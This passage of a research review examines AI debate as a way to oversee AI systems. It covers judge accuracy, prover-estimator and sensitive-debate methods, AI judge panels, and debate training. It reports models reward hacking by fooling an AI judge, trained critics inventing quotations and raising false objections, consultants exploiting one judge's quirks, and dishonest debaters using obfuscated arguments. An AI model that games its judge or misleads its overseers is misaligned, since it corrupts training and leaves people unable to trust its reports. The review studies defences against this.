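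*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* tested whether this matters. The researchers trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B, either as a consultant or as a debater, using questions about short stories. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human judges' decisions. It could see only the parts of each story that the speakers quoted. Here is its accuracy, averaged over the stages of training:

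| What the judge read | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants side by side | 75% |
| A debate with replies | 77% |

Adding a second side accounted for seven of the nine points between one consultant and a debate. The other two could have come from the replies or from the training. The researchers then trained models to give only one speech each. The judge was as accurate with these short debates as with the longer ones, so the replies don't seem to have helped.

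The training seemed to help. At first, the judge was equally accurate with one-speech debaters and one-speech consultants. From halfway through the training, it was more accurate with the debaters, although their lead over the fully trained consultants was not statistically significant.

In the longer version, debaters learned to quote the story about twice as much. Consultants quoted it less, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches repeated their first. Debaters who did well with the trained judge also did well with an ordinary version of GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation for consultants was only 0.51, so they seem to have partly learned the quirks of one judge.

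This suggests that a model trained to debate might also write better pairs of arguments for users than a chatbot that has only received a prompt. But the study had no human judges, so it doesn't show whether people would benefit.

### Why checking one step could be enough

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems need. In the earlier example about counting primes, the debaters needed several turns to narrow their dispute down to one number. If Alice writes out all her work, Bob can get to the disputed step in one move. Suppose she says that 1,000 receipts add up to $48,210, and the judge has no time to add them up:

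1. Alice writes down the running total after each receipt.
2. If her final figure is wrong, at least one running total doesn't equal the previous total plus the next receipt.
3. Bob points to one of these mistakes.
4. The judge looks at that receipt and the totals before and after it, and does one addition.

If Alice's figure is right and she reports her running totals honestly, Bob has no mistake to point to. Whether or not her figure is right, the judge has to do only one of the 1,000 additions to settle the dispute.

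Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge has to read at most log₂(m) + 3 bits for a calculation made up of m simple logical steps. The judge needs log₂(m) bits to learn which step Bob is pointing to, and three more for that step's result and its two inputs. For a million steps, the total is about 23 bits, and doubling the number of steps adds one more.

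The same method can shorten a long debate. Alice writes out every step the judge would take to check the debate, and Bob points to one mistake in those steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a question with a million bits of input needs only around 20 bits of checking, however complex it is. That is a little optimistic, since 20 bits is roughly the minimum for a question that depends on every bit of input. If checking the debate takes a trillion steps, their formula allows up to 43 bits, which is still very little.

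The result assumes Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the mistake. It also assumes the judge checks the disputed step correctly. A step in real research might be "this control group is a fair comparison", which is much harder to check than an addition.

Irving and colleagues raised similar doubts when they proposed debate. A debate follows one line of evidence, but many judgments depend on weighing several. One debater can summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part. This works if the pieces of evidence can be added together, but it may not work otherwise. Some arguments may also depend on concepts that the judge can't understand.

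### When neither side can find the mistake

A dishonest debater can exploit the limited computing power of real AI systems. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor.

Bob can run a quick test to show the number isn't prime, so he knows Alice is wrong about one of the ranges. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. If the rules make him challenge one range, he will probably pick one that Alice is right about. She can then divide that range into ten more, and she doesn't need to know where the factor is either.

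This is known as the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has appeared in both experiments and theory. The judge can't solve it by siding with Bob whenever he says there is a mistake he can't find, because Bob could say the same about a correct argument.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change Bob's task. He no longer has to find the mistake, only to estimate how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true:

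1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for them.
3. Alice picks a smaller claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that claim, until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice gains if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses if she is wrong, in proportion to the size of the error. For the prime number, Bob can say that each range has a 90% chance of containing no factor, but that there is no chance that all ten contain none. If Alice picks a range and says that 90% is too low, she is right nine times out of ten and gains 0.1, and she is wrong one time out of ten and loses 0.9. On average she gains nothing, so she has no reason to use an argument whose flaw she can't locate herself.

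The paper proves that, with a limited amount of extra computing power, Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't profitably challenge on average. The extra power needed grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims, so Alice can use only a few claims at each step.

Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by giving low probabilities to many of their parts. So an honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing when each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong.

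For example, suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. Overturning that majority requires a quarter of the supporting studies to be wrong. If a random quarter of them are wrong, each has a 1/4 chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. Here is the lowest possible ρ for some arguments:

| Argument | ρ |
| --- | --- |
| Two thirds of the studies support the drug, and the majority decides | 4 |
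| Ten claims must all be true | 10 |
| 50 of 99 studies support the drug, and the majority decides | 50 |

The argument about the ten ranges is of the second type, so it could fail even if the number were prime. An honest Alice would need a more stable argument. Some true claims may not have one, and the method rejects those claims as a precaution.

The guarantee may also be too weak to be of much use in training. With ρ = 4 and five levels of smaller claims, an honest Alice can count on an average reward of only 1/4⁶, or 1/4,096, when the final human judgment is worth up to 1. (The version from July 2026 also corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier one, which had defined stability differently.)

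*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler method for the same class of problems. Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks one of her smaller claims at random, with probabilities that depend on the form of the argument. If Alice falsely says that two thirds of the studies support the drug, at least a quarter of the studies she counts as supporting it do not support it. Bob therefore has at least a 1/4 chance of picking one of those, even if he doesn't know which they are. This guarantee holds for every question, while the 2025 guarantee holds only on average.

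If the debate has five levels like this, Bob's chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom could be as low as 1/4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. Catching Alice with 99% probability might then take about 4,700 repetitions of the debate, each with a human judgment. That is far fewer than the roughly 9.5 billion judgments needed to check 99 studies at every level, but far more than the few bits that are enough when Bob can find the mistake himself. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better on these problems if it uses only people's verdicts and no information about how they reach them.

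### Tests with AI judges

These proofs don't show whether real language models argue and judge well enough for debate to work. Researchers often test this with a weaker model as the judge, which is cheaper than recruiting people. In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that debate helped these judges when only the debaters could see the source text. When the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

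*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* repeated this harder test with newer models, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles whose answers software can check. One model proposed a solution and defended it, with or without a critic, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. The critic could agree with the solution, so unlike a devil's advocate, it didn't have to attack correct answers.

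| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

(The score is out of 100 and gives equal weight to how well the judge classifies right and wrong solutions. With a simpler prompt, the gain for Qwen3.5-122B was 7.3.)

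In the three pairs where the critic helped, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected about the same share of right ones. People who saw both sides usually rejected more right answers too. As in several earlier experiments, further replies made no measurable difference.

The paper concludes that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks its claims. Solving more problems than the judge isn't enough. Qwen3.5-122B and gpt-oss-120B each solved about 9 percentage points more problems than their judges, but only Qwen3.5-122B was a useful critic.

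In the two pairs where the critic didn't help, the critic was only about as good as the judge at classifying solutions, and the judge did much less of its own checking after seeing the critique. Because these two problems occurred together, five pairs are too few to show which matters more. The three pairs where the critic helped were also the most capable, which could be the real reason it helped.

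Even if the critic has to be better than the judge, a developer still needs the judge because they may not be able to trust the critic. The critics in this experiment had no particular incentive to mislead anyone, so it doesn't show how well a judge would handle a critic that did.

Debates about unfamiliar technologies had made people more accurate. When Carro and colleagues gave the same kind of debates to AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). The researchers ran more than 40 experiments with AI judges, so one or two results like GPT-5.2's could easily be due to chance.

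Both models were right about 85% of the time before reading anything, whereas people had been close to chance. The debates could therefore correct fewer of the models' answers and had more chances to turn a right answer wrong. This makes the models a poor substitute for judges who know much less than the AI they supervise.

### Training with a critic

Experiments that only prompt models can't show what happens when models are trained on the judge's decisions. The models might get better at the task, or they might learn to score higher without getting better at it, which researchers call reward hacking.

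In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult maths problems. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge provides the rewards. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training.

In the ordinary version, the judge read a solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, it also read a critique. The same model learned to write both solutions and critiques, and the critique earned more when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress, except in a third version that used them as the reward:

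| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy reached |
| --- | --- |
| Judge who read only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also read a critique | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

The critic raised peak accuracy by only two points, but its larger benefit was keeping accuracy close to that peak as training continued. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to fool the judge. This stability matters because developers would use an AI judge mainly for tasks where nobody knows the right answers, so they couldn't tell when to stop training.

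Letting the solver reply to the critique also helped when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The judge became more reliable and the solver more accurate. Replies brought no advantage with the normal judge. They may therefore be more useful in training with a weak judge than most of the tests with finished models suggest.

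Showing the judge two solutions to compare did not help on its own. The model learned to fool that judge faster than it fooled a judge who saw only one solution, so the benefit seems to have come from criticism rather than comparison.

However, a critic that is useful in training could be a bad one to show users. Early in training, this critic often accepted solutions as correct, but by the end it rarely did, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct ones. It learned to object to ambiguous wording as well as real gaps in the reasoning. With the weakened judge, it also invented quotations. Someone checking a mostly accurate AI would see many bad objections from a critic like this.

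The researchers also had to limit critiques to 150 words. In early tests without a limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every time. A short limit may prevent this but leave too little room to explain a subtle mistake.

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a model in a similar way, also on maths. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver in that study became more accurate, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with false objections. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could already solve. The two teams agree that debate training can improve mathematical accuracy but disagree on whether it reduces reward hacking.

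Neither result shows that debate training would work for questions without a clear right answer, such as whether a research plan is sensible. Even for maths, the critic in the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues had trouble using its knowledge. It learned to classify solutions accurately in a separate test, but made only slow progress when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth.

### Would several judges be harder to fool?

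Debaters can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. One proposed remedy is to use several judges who differ from each other. As with votes among people, this can't correct a mistake that most of the judges share, such as falling for a trick that exploits a weakness they have in common.

Voudouris and colleagues made a theoretical case for diverse juries in 2026, and Carro and colleagues tested the idea. Panels of three to seven AI judges were not significantly more accurate after a debate, regardless of how the researchers combined their answers. When similar judges discussed a case, a lone judge with the right answer was more likely to abandon it than a lone judge with the wrong answer was to correct it. The pattern reversed in diverse panels, which is some reason to prefer them. But the debaters had not trained against the judges, so the experiment didn't test whether a diverse panel is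 harder to exploit.

### What can user studies tell this research?

Developers who rely on people to judge debates need to know what sways those judges, and user studies can help them find out. For example, people tend to move towards an answer they know the AI favours. In debates used for training, the developer can avoid this by hiding which side the AI would have chosen. This is harder in a display for users, who may need the AI's verdict to make a good decision.

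But a display that is too inaccurate for users may still be accurate enough for training. Suppose a judge picks the right side 70% of the time. A person relying on one verdict has a 30% chance of being misled. Over thousands of training questions, though, honest answers would win 70% of the time, so honesty would clearly be the better strategy.

Training an AI through two-sided argument works only if the judge's mistakes are random. If a judge is right 95% of the time but always accepts the same false claim about medicine, training will teach the AI to make that claim. User studies mostly report average accuracy, which doesn't show whether mistakes are random or consistent. For training, it would be more useful to know which questions people consistently get wrong and which kinds of argument mislead them.

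Successes in user studies may also depend on things people know and the AI doesn't. In a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a language model did better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who talked with the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. They suggest that some of the gain came from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. This strategy would help less as models learn more, and it wouldn't help at all with a question only the AI understands.

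The user studies also can't show how arguments change when an AI has been trained to persuade its judge, because nearly all the displays in this report used arguments from people or from models that had only been prompted. Researchers could test this by showing people arguments from the same model before and after it was trained to win debates.

Training experiments can show whether a critic keeps an AI accurate, but not whether its critiques help a person. The main result of the maths experiment was the accuracy of the solutions, which would benefit users of the final model even if they read no critiques.
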